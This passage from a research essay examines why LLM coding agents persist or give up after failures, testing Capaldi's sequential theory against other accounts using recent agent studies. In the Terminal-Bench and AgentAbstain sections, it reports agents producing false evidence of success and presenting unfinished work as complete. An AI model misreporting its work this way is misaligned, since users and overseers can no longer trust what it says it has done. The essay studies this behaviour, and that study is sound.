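A fair test of run length would have to keep the success rate per attempt constant. Suppose half the tasks in one training set pass on the first attempt and half pass after two failures. In another set, three quarters pass on the first attempt and a quarter pass after four failures. Four tasks from either set involve four failures and four successes on average, so the success rate is 50% in both. The sequential account predicts more persistence in the agent trained on the longer runs of failures. The rate account predicts no difference between the two agents. The uncertainty account doesn't predict more persistence after the longer runs either, because the outcome of the first attempt is easier to predict in that set.

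How much longer the agent should persist depends on how quickly the learned signal weakens once the number of failures goes beyond the trained range. As an illustration, let the strength of the signal be

$$s = e^{-d/4},$$

where $d$ is the number of failures beyond the longest trained run. At the fifteenth failure, an agent trained on runs of one is 14 failures beyond its experience, and the signal has a strength of 0.03. After trained runs of three it is 0.05, and after runs of ten it is 0.29.

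The curve is only illustrative. Nobody has measured it for an agent, and the 4 is arbitrary. If it were 10, the three strengths would be 0.25, 0.30 and 0.61. They would keep the same order, but the agent trained on runs of one would still have a fairly strong signal.

The curve generally predicts that persistence grows by a fixed amount, whereas the rate account predicts that it grows in proportion. If the agent stops once the signal falls below 0.1, it stops at the eleventh failure after trained runs of one, at the thirteenth after runs of three and at the twentieth after runs of ten, so each extra failure in the trained run adds one to the stopping point. In the rate account, halving the success rate doubles the number of failures the agent tolerates. But this contrast assumes that similarity depends on the difference between two failure counts. If it depends on their ratio, the sequential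 account also predicts a proportional increase.

Varying the amount of training is a stricter test. In Capaldi's theory, longer runs of failure produce more persistence than short ones only after enough training, and before that short runs can produce more. The other accounts don't obviously predict this reversal, so finding it in an agent would be good evidence for the sequential account. Miller and colleagues didn't find it in people, however.

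### Success on a predictable attempt

Now suppose the tests in training reveal one fault at a time, so the agent always passes on its third attempt. On a blocked task, the third attempt fails, which never happened in training. In the uncertainty account, that failure is very informative, and the agent should soon stop. The search-value account predicts the same, because the agent has never seen a fourth attempt succeed.

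Under the sequential account, the agent should keep trying for some time, because three failures in the context are much like the two that used to come before success. On the illustrative curve, the signal still has a strength of 0.78 at the third failure and weakens gradually after that. A comparable test on rats by Wilcher and colleagues favored the uncertainty account.

### Unfamiliar errors

In Capaldi's theory, what an animal learns from one disappointment can carry over to another. Capaldi and Ziff (1969) gave rats large rewards on only some trials, then made the reward small. After such a drop, rats sometimes run more slowly than rats that only ever had the small reward, but these rats didn't if large rewards had followed nonrewarded trials in training. Capaldi's explanation is that a small reward leaves a memory similar to the memory of an empty goal box, which had become a signal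 to run.

For an agent, this means persistence should decline gradually as errors become less similar to those in training. An agent trained on failed tests should keep trying longer after a new failed test than after a refused network connection. In the search-value account, persistence depends less on how familiar the error looks than on whether the agent can fix it. In the imitation account, the agent does what people usually do after that kind of error message. After "permission denied", it might ask an administrator for access or retry the command with higher privileges.

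### Removing the record of failure

Capaldi's experiments with food between trials suggest the most useful version of this test. A developer could have the program around the model delete each failed attempt from the context before the next begins. The agent would fail and later succeed as often as before, but it would never earn a reward with a failure in its context. The sequential account predicts that, when failures later stay in the context, this agent will persist less than one whose failures were never deleted. The rate account predicts no difference, because the success rate is the same.

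Removing the record of failures during the test is less informative because both accounts predict more attempts. An agent that judges its chances by the number of failures would start counting from zero. On the sequential account, the agent would make more attempts because a context without failures looks like the start of a task, where training has most consistently rewarded starting work.

Agents already lose parts of this record when a long context has to be shortened. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 300 points from recorded runs just before the language model Qwen3-8B chose its next action. The model repeated its most recent tool call in 3.3% of samples when the record of that call was still in the context, and in 48.8% when the researchers removed it. A test of persistence therefore has to control for shortened contexts, because an agent may repeat an action only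 because it has lost the record of its earlier attempt.

### More impossible tasks in training

The rate and search-value accounts make opposite predictions here. In the earlier example, where 20% of tasks were impossible and each attempt carried a penalty of 0.05, it was best to stop after nine failures. If half the tasks are impossible, it is best to stop after five, because the same number of failures makes it more likely that the task is impossible.

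In the rate account, making more of the tasks impossible simply lowers the success rate. The chance of success on the first attempt drops from 24% to 15%. If first attempts are a fair measure of the rate, an agent that used to tolerate nine failures should now tolerate about fourteen.

The sequential account's prediction depends on the training rule. Under a plain outcome reward, impossible tasks produce no update, so adding more of them should do little to change how often the agent retries. With a penalty for each failed attempt, training would favor episodes that stop earlier, and long runs of failure could become a signal to stop.

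An agent that gives up on everything would also look better on impossible tasks, so a test needs solvable tasks for comparison. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) automatically turns solvable tasks into closely matched impossible ones, then uses an agent's mistakes on these pairs to improve its *harness*, the software around the model. The improved harness made agents better both at stopping on impossible tasks and at completing possible ones. Persistence therefore depends partly on the harness, so a test of the five accounts should use the same harness throughout.

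### A way to hand the task back

A "hand back to the user" command changes the search-value calculation if handing back has some value. Suppose handing a task back is worth half as much as solving it, no matter when the agent does it. In the example with 20% impossible tasks, another attempt is then worthwhile only while its chance of success is above 10%, instead of 5%, because success gains the agent only half a point more than handing back. The best stopping point moves from nine failures to six.

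The sequential account gives less reason to expect a change, because the same failures are still a cue to continue and the new command has no history of reward. But Hochman and Erev found that partial reinforcement had a negative overall effect on people's choices when the alternative was attractive. The sequential account can therefore allow for the effect of a good alternative if the agent has learned that it is good.

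In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a command for requesting human help and instructions on when to use it. Agents then stopped much sooner on blocked tasks, but the instructions also allowed them to leave the task unfinished, and that permission may explain some of the change. A fairer test would give both groups the permission and only one of them the command.

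Researchers also have to decide what counts as handing a task back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) doesn't count a run in which the agent works around the failure of a necessary tool and then presents the result as complete. An agent that makes few attempts and then claims success has stopped early, but it hasn't told the user what is missing.

### Trying something else and repeating the same call

Agents that make the same number of attempts can differ greatly in how often they repeat themselves. *Knowing When to Stop* identifies the step at which an agent's own feedback is enough to show that it needs outside help, then counts distinct tool calls and exact repeats separately. When the agent lost its connection to the working environment early in the run, 79.3% of Kimi K2.5's subsequent calls were repeats, compared with 5.9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Yet across all the blocks that required outside help,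 both models reached the step limit in nearly nine out of ten runs. Even distinct calls may not reflect different strategies, since changing one word in a hopeless command makes it a new call.

The search-value account predicts varied attempts when the environment is predictable, because an unchanged command will fail again. It predicts exact repetition only when a fault might clear by itself. The sequential account could predict either. A rat repeats the same run, so a literal reading of the theory predicts exact repetition. But a coding agent trained on reliable tests succeeds only after changing something, so training should turn failure into a cue to try something different. If the training tasks contain many temporary faults, the agent could learn to repeat the call instead. The rate and uncertainty accounts predict how long an agent continues but not what it tries.

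An agent that learned by imitating people should mostly vary its attempts. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) assumes, without measuring it, that three identical actions in a row exceed normal human trial and error. Fine-tuning on successful examples doesn't reliably prevent repetition. In *DeLoop*, 57.3% of Qwen3-8B's runs with a shortened context contained at least one call that repeated an earlier call and got the same result. After fine-tuning on solved runs, the share was still 42.7%. This is weak evidence about imitating people, however, because the solved runs were not records of human debugging.

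Language models can also repeat a call exactly because they tend to copy text already in their context, a simpler cause that none of the five accounts includes. Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on deliberately wrong calls. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the wrong one rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the context contained that call and its error message. About 83% of the effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, so most of it came from the call itself.

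When the models ran freely, deleting the failed call multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because it restored the context in which the model had chosen that call. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure worked better, removing 76% of the increase in the failed call's log-probability. The context still differed from the original, but it no longer contained the exact text to copy.

These models are far smaller than current coding agents, and within each model family, copying was weaker in larger models. *TIDE* (2026) also found that larger models repeat failed actions less than smaller ones in the same family. Frequent exact repetition, especially by a small model, is therefore weak evidence for the sequential account.

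Sometimes the program around the model causes the repetition. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 cases in which this program could loop without an effective limit. One program kept requesting a plan from the model until it received one in the right format. Researchers testing persistence should exclude such loops before attributing repetition to training.

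### Does the sequential account add anything?

The most serious objection to the sequential account is that ordinary reward maximization already explains everything the account does. If retries tend to be rewarded, the update rule trains the agent to continue when its context contains failures. Calling those failures "memories of nonreward" doesn't change the prediction. Gershman and colleagues note that even the partial reinforcement extinction effect can appear in an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent.

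I think this objection is right about training. It is less convincing for blocked tasks, because reward maximization alone doesn't determine what an agent will do in situations that never affected its reward. If training contained no impossible tasks, an agent that stops sensibly and one that tries forever could have earned the same score. To predict which one will result from training, we need a further assumption about how the agent generalizes. The sequential account assumes that the agent continues to the extent that its current failures resemble the ones that came before success.

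An experiment can test that assumption by separating how familiar an error looks from whether the agent can fix it. Suppose two tests require opposite answers for the year 1900, so every edit fails at least one of them, and the errors look like those from ordinary failed tests. An agent guided by similarity should keep editing, while one that correctly estimates its chances should stop. Suppose instead that an unfamiliar build tool stops with an error message that includes the one setting to change. The agent guided by similarity should be more likely to give up, while the one that estimates its chances should change the setting and continue.

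Another test would compare two agents that differ only in whether their training contained short or long runs of failure. Both would get a task with a clear message that only an administrator can grant access. Neither has a realistic chance of success, so the search-value account predicts that both will stop almost immediately. The sequential account predicts that the agent trained on longer runs will continue for longer, even though both have the same information.

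A defender of ordinary reward maximization could reply that real agents don't estimate their chances perfectly. They learn what errors mean from training, so their estimates may also depend on familiarity and run length. The two accounts would then be hard to tell apart, and the sequential account would be a specific claim about how reward-trained agents generalize, not an alternative to reward maximization. But if trained run length makes no difference once the agent knows it can't succeed, there is little reason to bring in Capaldi's theory.

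## How often failure is followed by success in recorded agent runs

A failure can become a learned cue to continue only if agents often fail and then succeed within the same episode. This happens fairly often on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that gives credit only for the final result. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs of these tasks by seven models in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and human annotators checked them. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% (about 433 runs, or 24% of the total) had recovered from at least one error.

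This count includes every mistaken step, even one that produced no message, but Capaldi's theory applies only to failures the agent can see. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. These figures imply that about 35% of runs with a visible error succeeded, compared with about 32% of those without one, so a visible error barely predicted how a run would end.

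Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed recoveries took a median of 12. A step is smaller than an attempt, so five steps may cover only one or two tries. *SOD* (2026) describes a longer string of failures, in which a small model's code failed three times in a row with an indentation error during training. The model then rewrote the code from scratch and succeeded, giving an N-length of three. The paper uses this episode to illustrate a training method, so it doesn't show how common such strings are.

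### The odds after each further failure

Better figures on strings of failure come from small programming problems. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gave 18 models a first try at the short Python problems in a benchmark called HumanEval, then up to five rounds of debugging. They measured how effective each attempt was on the problems still unsolved, and fitted the curve

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t},$$

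where $E_0$ is the success rate of the first program, $t$ is the number of failures so far, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the success rate falls. The fitted curves give these chances of success on the next attempt:

| Model | First program | After 1 failure | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 59% | 42% | 30% | 21% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 76% | 48% | 30% | 19% | 8% |
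| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 20% | 5% | 1% | under 1% |

On Qwen2.5-Coder's curve, the model failed only once on about 63% of the problems it solved after failing, and twice on another 21%. Most N-lengths would therefore be very short, though these are old models on easy problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the 18 models, solved everything within about two attempts, which left no curve to fit.

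The success rate can fall with each retry even if failing doesn't make the next attempt worse, because the easier problems get solved first and drop out. Suppose a model has a 60% chance per attempt on half of the problems it failed at first and a 5% chance on the other half, and that these chances never change. Its first retry solves about 33% of the problems, its second 21% of those left, its third 13% and its fourth 9%, which looks very much like exponential decay. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4 gained almost nothing by its third debugging attempt while a much smaller model was still gaining at its fifth, and offers a similar explanation, that GPT-4 had already solved most of what it could.

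The same problem affects the figures for an early coding agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after one failed edit. Perhaps the failed edit made later attempts less likely to succeed, or perhaps the edits that failed once were harder to begin with.

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) argues that failed attempts confuse the agent. Its evidence is that a commercial coding agent solved 76.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects, on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt had independently had a 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang explains the gap by assuming that the failed attempt stays in the context and lowers the success rate of each later attempt to 11.3%. But Yang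 calculated that rate from the same two results, so the explanation's close fit to them is not evidence that it is right.

Yang's own comparison cases suggest otherwise. OpenHands, an open-source agent, started afresh on every retry. It solved 26.8% of tasks on one try and 44.1% within five, whereas five independent tries with a 26.8% chance of success each would have solved 79.0%. Its context contained no earlier failed attempts that could have caused this shortfall, and Yang attributes it to some tasks being harder than others. Differences in difficulty could also explain much of the first gap.

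Some evidence does suggest that errors lead to further errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites repeated runs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. A tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the standard route through a task if the previous call had departed from it. This comparison controlled for model and task, so differences in task difficulty are a less likely explanation.

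### A better attempt or another draw?

A retry can succeed because the agent learned something from the failure, or just because it got another chance. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) tried to separate these two causes using a simulated robot arm. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote short Python programs to lift a cube or stack one cube on another. The researchers gave each of 252 failed programs up to five retries, resetting the scene each time.

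| What the model received before a retry | Failures recovered within five retries |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the failure | 68.3% |
| Standard advice for its type of failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different type of failure | 86.1% |
| The same advice for every failure on that task | 86.1% |
| The failed program to revise, plus advice for its type of failure | 21.4% |

In the first four conditions, the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one. Without any feedback, its retries behaved almost exactly like independent draws. In a separate test on 700 scenes, 19.3% of first programs succeeded. If every retry had the same chance, five retries would recover

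$$1-(1-0.193)^5 \approx 65.8\%$$

of the failures. The model recovered 66.7%.

Advice helped from the first retry, and advice meant for another type of failure worked about as well as matching advice, although the uncertainty leaves room for a difference of several percentage points. Giving the advice before the first attempt raised the initial success rate from 19.3% to 36.9%, though this also changed the wording of the instruction. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from general guidance about the task. But on a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, the standard advice to grasp the object at its center lowered the recovery rate from 97.5% to 82.5%.

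Revising the failed program five times recovered only about as many failures as writing one fresh program would be expected to. Aphale and Singh note that the model both saw the old program and was told to edit it, so they can't say which caused the drop. In an earlier comparison, having the model critique its failure before starting again also did worse than plain retrying, at 56.0% against 70.6%.

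Error messages may still be useful to coding agents. The robot feedback sorted failures into only 14 types, so it was much less specific than the failed test for 1900 in the leap-year run. Rewriting a short robot program also takes little work, while an agent that has taken forty steps to find a bug in a large project would lose much more by starting over.

Still, fresh starts often help on small programming problems too. When Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation after a set number of failures, without allowing extra attempts, accuracy rose in 16 of 18 comparisons across nine models. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 72.6% to 82.3%, while some other gains were under one percentage point. By contrast, deleting failed calls made the small models Gumaan tested repeat themselves more and didn't change their task success. A fresh start can help only if the model samples its answers with some randomness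 or something else in the context changes.

There is little evidence on larger tasks. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), one of 20 attempts succeeded under the ordinary procedure and none of 20 succeeded with a refreshed context, a difference too small to show that either procedure works better. The 38 usable failed runs produced 37 different patches, so the agents were not simply repeating themselves. Giving a model all the failed patches as rejected hypotheses also brought no improvement.

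According to the sequential account, an outcome reward will strengthen an agent's tendency to continue after failure as long as the earlier failures are still in the context when it succeeds. This holds even if each retry is just a new attempt that makes no use of them.

### How successful runs differ from failed ones

Failed runs are usually longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that they were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the agent and benchmark. But hard tasks produce both longer runs and more failures, so we can't tell from this comparison whether continuing helps.

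In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) collected 9,374 runs by 19 agents built from eight harnesses and 14 models. Nearly every agent had tried all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the researchers had enough data to compare runs on the same task. They used fixed rules to assign each step one of 13 symbols, with separate symbols for a clean edit, an edit with a syntax error, a passing test and a failing test.

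Within each agent, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. The successful runs came from different agents, and stronger agents may work longer, so this difference doesn't mean that the unsuccessful agents would have passed if they had continued.

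Success was more closely related to how an agent used its steps. Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent more of their steps on validation also solved more tasks (0.50), though one agent solved 78% of tasks with almost no validation. With only 19 agents, all three correlations could be due to some agents using better models.

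Repeated failure ended differently in two 32-step runs on the same bug. An agent using Kimi K2 first read through the code, then went through a series of edits and failures before a test passed. An agent using GPT-4 edited at its first step, then alternated between edits and runtime errors until the end. Mehtiyev and Assunção report how agents spent their steps, but not how the chance of recovery changed from one failure to the next. Their symbols could be used to count the failures before each passing test.

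The agents also used much the same strategy whether a bug needed a small fix or a large one. This is at most weak evidence that they follow fixed habits rather than judging each task, because an agent doesn't know the size of the correct fix in advance. The finding also concerns reading, editing and validation rather than persistence after failure.

Successful and failed runs on Terminal-Bench differed more clearly in how the agent responded to errors. Before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. After that point, only 18% of the failed runs ended quickly. In the rest, the agent mostly repaired the wrong problem (24% of failed runs), repeated the same approach (15%), ran checks that could no longer help (28%) or produced false evidence of success (15%).

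These figures don't measure over-persistence. Zhao and colleagues identified the point of no recovery in hindsight, as the point after which the agent never corrected its mistake. The agent often had no sign of trouble at that point. In one run, GPT-5 built a website in the wrong directory, and the first visible error came 17 steps after this point. An outside obstacle caused the decisive error in only 8.8% of failed runs, so most of these agents were not facing conditions like extinction.

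Runs in which an agent repeats an action fail more often than others, but some still succeed. In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues counted a run as looping if the agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result. Across six models working with shortened histories, an average of 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of other runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the failure rates were 48% and 12%, so about half of its looping runs still succeeded. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) used a stricter definition, counting only cases where the agent took the same action in the same situation at least three times. Its agent did this in 44 of 134 simulated household tasks and completed 14 of those 44. In a map-reading task, it did so in 64 of 100 runs and succeeded in only three of those.

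An outcome reward reinforces everything in a successful run, so it could teach an agent, especially a weak one, to repeat itself. *SciAgentGym* (2026) analyzed 6,617 tool errors in scientific tasks and found that weaker models often called similar tools again without learning anything new.

### From benchmark runs to training episodes

Benchmark runs can differ greatly from the episodes a model trained on. A model fails more often early in training, and developers often leave out tasks that it always or never solves. The remaining tasks probably produce more recoveries than a benchmark that includes many trivial and impossible tasks.

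An outcome reward also gives no credit for recoveries in failed episodes, which an observer would count. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 bugs that no agent solved, although the fixes were short. The best agents' patches passed the agents' own tests but failed the hidden ones. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, the median failed run before training passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. Many failed episodes therefore probably contain real recoveries, which training with an outcome reward would discourage.

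The public training data in *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes about 14,100 successful runs by a large model, collected for smaller models to imitate. Many of these runs include mistakes on the way to the solution. Training keeps the mistaken actions in the context but teaches the smaller model to produce only the other actions, including those that came after a mistake. *SWE-Mirror* (2025) reports that this method worked better than deleting the mistaken steps, at every amount of data tested. Models can therefore learn to continue after a failure even before reinforcement learning begins, as assumed in the imitation account.

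A reinforcement learning set-up can also fix in advance how many failures come before a success. The main set-up of *FC-SWE* allows a second try only if the first fails, and it never allows a third, so every rewarded recovery across the two linked tries follows exactly one failed submission. In ordinary agent training, the number depends on the model and the task, and changes as the model improves.

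The training episodes of most closed commercial models aren't public, so outsiders can't count the failures that came before rewards. Even a full count from benchmark runs wouldn't separate the effect of failing from task difficulty. Researchers can separate them by inserting temporary faults on purpose, as Chen and colleagues did in *Knowing When to Stop*, because the same task can then run with and without the failure.

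## Experiments that train models on failure and retry

A researcher could test whether longer runs of failure before success make an agent more persistent by training two copies of a model, varying only the length of those runs, and then giving both a blocked task. No published study appears to have done this, but several recent experiments vary how often a model fails before it succeeds, whether it may try again, or whether it is rewarded for stopping.

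### Different numbers of failures before a success

The closest design comes from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, who trained small language models on puzzles in two stages. The models first imitated worked solutions written by a program, and then reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. The program could add any number of wrong turns to a solution. After each one, the written reasoning returned to the last valid step and continued correctly. In Countdown, the model had to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. These were the final accuracies for two models:

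| Puzzle and model | No wrong turns | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% | – | – |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% | – | – |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | – | – | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | – | – | 32.1% | 28.0% |

On a third, easier puzzle, training on solutions without wrong turns worked best. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracking in the training examples. The smaller model's two scores of zero on Sudoku suggest that training was also rather unstable.

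This experiment comes close to testing the prediction about longer runs of failure, but it can't settle it. Accuracy doesn't show how long a model would search a Sudoku board that has no solution. The success rate also fell as the number of failures rose. Every example ended in a correct answer, so if each wrong turn counts as a failed attempt, the success rate per attempt is 50% with one wrong turn and 9% with ten. The sequential and rate accounts would both predict more persistence after ten. Correct steps also came between the wrong turns, so ten wrong turns may be closer to ten short failures than to one long run.

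The same program could generate two training sets for a fair comparison. Both would have the same average number of wrong turns per solution, but the wrong turns would come in runs of different lengths. The test after training would need to include some unsolvable boards and give the models an output for giving up.

### Told only that the answer was wrong

In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems. After a wrong answer, the model saw only a message such as "Try again", which, much like an empty goal box, contains almost no information. Its earlier answers stayed in the context. The episode ended when the model answered correctly or reached the turn limit, which was one, five or ten turns during training.

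A model trained with a limit of one attempt never earns a reward with a failure in its context. When the researchers later let such a model try five times, it gave the same wrong answer all five times in about 70% of the cases it failed. They also compared other published models before and after single-turn reinforcement learning, and the share of distinct answers fell in all of them. It fell from 38.0% to 15.4% in one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 78.0% to 65.7% in one with 32 billion.

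The explanation that they offer has little to do with failure. Reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. If the model ignores the feedback and gives answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$ each time, two tries agree with probability

$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \ge e^{-H(q)},$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. As the entropy falls, repetition has to become more common. So an agent that keeps submitting the same answer need not have learned that persistence pays.

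With five tries at each test problem, the original model solved 52.3%, the model trained on single turns 79.7%, and the model trained on five turns 88.5%. Raising the training limit from five turns to ten did not significantly improve the results further, although it allowed up to nine failures before a success instead of four.

Part of the gain depended on the "Try again" message. In a version of the training that replaced it with a blank, the peak success rate was more than eight percentage points lower. This is at best a partial test of the prediction about removing the failure record during training, because only the message was removed and the wrong answers should still have been in the context.

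The results support one part of the sequential account, the claim that rewards earned while failures are in the context change what a model does after a failure. They don't show when the model would stop, because the program kept prompting it for another answer until the turns ran out. The model could only repeat an answer or try a new one.

That choice also responds to the reward. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried a reward of $0.5^n$ for a correct answer on turn $n$, which is 0.5 on the first turn and about 0.03 on the fifth. The model then needed about 10% fewer answers per problem, with no loss of success. Since it couldn't give up, it must have found correct answers sooner. They also subtracted a penalty of

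$$\lambda\left(1-\frac{E}{T}\right)$$

from the reward, where $E$ is the number of distinct answers in $T$ turns and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Five identical wrong answers cost $0.8\lambda$, while five different ones cost nothing. This gives training a way to tell failed episodes apart, which a plain outcome reward lacks, so it could teach a model to vary its attempts even on a problem that it never solves. It would not teach the model to make fewer of them.

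### Rewarding what comes after a failure

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, went further and rewarded only text written after a failure. When a model failed a task, the program prompted it to write a short reflection on what had gone wrong and then try again. If the second try succeeded, GRPO reinforced only the reflection, so every reward followed exactly one failure.

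Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved on its second try about 4% of the Countdown problems it had failed on its first. After training, it solved about 16%. For Qwen2-7B on a test of calling software functions, the figures were 9% and 18%. First tries improved too, although training never rewarded them. The smaller model's first-try success rate on Countdown rose from 6.0% to 34.9%. Bensal and colleagues suspect that learning to write better reflections improves reasoning in general.

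Much of the benefit in this experiment appeared when the context contained no failure. That fits poorly with a strict version of the sequential account, in which a reward earned after a failure mainly strengthens what the model does after failures. But the experiment measured accuracy, and the program always imposed exactly one retry, so none of the predictions about blocked tasks applies to it directly.

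How often a retry helps during training depends heavily on the environment. *R³L* (2026) also has a model reflect and retry. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 73.9% of retries earned a higher reward than the first attempt in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 36.5% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Agents trained in the two environments would differ in how often failure led to improvement, but also in nearly everything else.

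In *ReZero*, Dao and Le (2025) rewarded a model directly for retrying. The model answered questions by searching a collection of documents, and it earned a bonus for each search after the first. It received the bonus only if it finished with an answer in the required format, but the answer didn't have to be correct. Llama 3.2 3B reached a peak accuracy of 46.88% with the bonus and 25.00% without it.

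The evaluation used only 32 pieces of text, so those peaks appear to represent 15 and 8 correct answers. Accuracy then fell to zero by step 450 of training with the bonus and by step 700 without it. The result is therefore weak evidence that the bonus makes a model better at searching. The bonus more clearly encourages longer episodes. On a question that the documents can't answer, an episode with six searches earns a larger bonus than one with two, whereas a plain outcome reward would give both zero. A developer can thus make an agent over-persistent by rewarding effort, without the mechanism that Capaldi described.

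### Effort on problems the model fails

Imitation can also change how long an agent works. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to copy about 59,400 command-line runs by a stronger model. They cut off every run after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, depending on the version. Later cut-offs left in more of what the stronger model did after something had gone wrong. Each version then attempted every Terminal-Bench task eight times.

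| Cut-off in tokens | Successful runs | Successful runs with an error on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 61 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 72 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 82 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 83 |

Between the last two versions, the average successful run grew from 10.8 to 12.7 steps with no gain in successes. Dang and colleagues interpret this as a shift to over-persistence. But these runs succeeded, so the extra steps weren't spent on tasks the agent couldn't complete. Solving a few more long tasks would also raise the average length of successful runs.

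The best example is a task involving a text editor. The 8,000-token version solved it in five of eight runs and averaged 13.0 steps per run. The 16,000-token version solved it three times and averaged 23.1 steps. The 4,000-token version doesn't fit the pattern, as it solved the task four times and averaged 28.3 steps.

The cut-offs also changed which endings the models saw. With the shortest cut-off, the only endings left in the data came from runs that had finished early, so a model could learn to stop early without learning anything about failure. The experiment is relevant to the prediction about longer runs of failure, but it changed the failures, recoveries and endings together. It does show that an agent's persistence can depend on its demonstrations before any reinforcement learning, as the imitation account assumes.

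*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) found that a small model put less effort into failed attempts after reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that reward makes models persist everywhere. The study counted how often the model backtracked in its reasoning on 80 physics problems, with 100 attempts at each. The average hardly changed, from 24.2 times per attempt before training to 23.9 after, but in attempts that ended in a wrong answer it fell from 31.4 to 27.7. Correct attempts grew from 3,594 to 5,399 tokens.

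The paper describes this as a shift of effort toward problems that the model can solve, as the search-value account predicts. But if training turned some long failures into long successes, the average length would fall among failures and rise among successes even if the model's habits stayed the same. Comparing only the problems that neither version of the model ever solved would settle which explanation is right. The model also received no feedback during its reasoning, so its changes of mind were not responses to visible failures.

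### Continuing with a task that has changed

So far these experiments mostly measure success. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent carries on with an action that no longer makes sense, which is closer to persistence. They took recorded runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (a set of simulated science tasks) and stopped each at a point where the next action was known. Then they replaced the task description with one for which that action was wrong and left the rest of the context unchanged. On a product page, for example, the recorded action might select blue when the new task requires red.

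They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 updates in each environment and counted how often it still produced the old action:

| Environment | Before training | After ordinary GRPO | After GRPO with altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.37% | 12.55% | 8.57% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.48% | 2.56% | 1.12% |
| WebShop | 10.00% | 34.77% | 28.37% |

The training in the last column also took some of the responses with a negative advantage, copied each one into the same context under a similar but different task, and made the response less likely there too. This reduced the use of old actions and improved success on kinds of tasks missing from training. The success rate rose from 46.7% to 59.4% in ALFWorld and by about four percentage points in the other two environments.

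A blocked task puts an agent in a similar position. The context resembles many earlier ones in which the next step led to a reward, but one piece of information indicates that the step is now useless. The sequential account assumes that the agent will tend to respond to the familiar context and take the step anyway, and training in these three environments did make agents do this more often.

But an agent that selects blue has not failed yet. The information against the action is a new instruction rather than an error message, and the experiment measures only the next action, not how many attempts the agent makes before it stops. So it tests none of the predictions in the table. An agent could ignore a changed instruction and still give up promptly after an error, or follow the new instruction and still keep retrying after an error.

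The increases could also simply reflect that training raises the probability a model assigns to what usually comes next, which alone would make the old action more common. The effect doesn't require rewards either. When Liu, Lin and colleagues trained seven models by imitation in the same environments, use of the old action rose in 20 of the 21 model-environment combinations. The exception was Qwen3-4B in WebShop, where imitation lowered it slightly and reinforcement learning more than tripled it. Even after ordinary GRPO, the agents avoided the old action in about two thirds of WebShop responses and in a much larger majority elsewhere.

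### Refusing problems that have no answer

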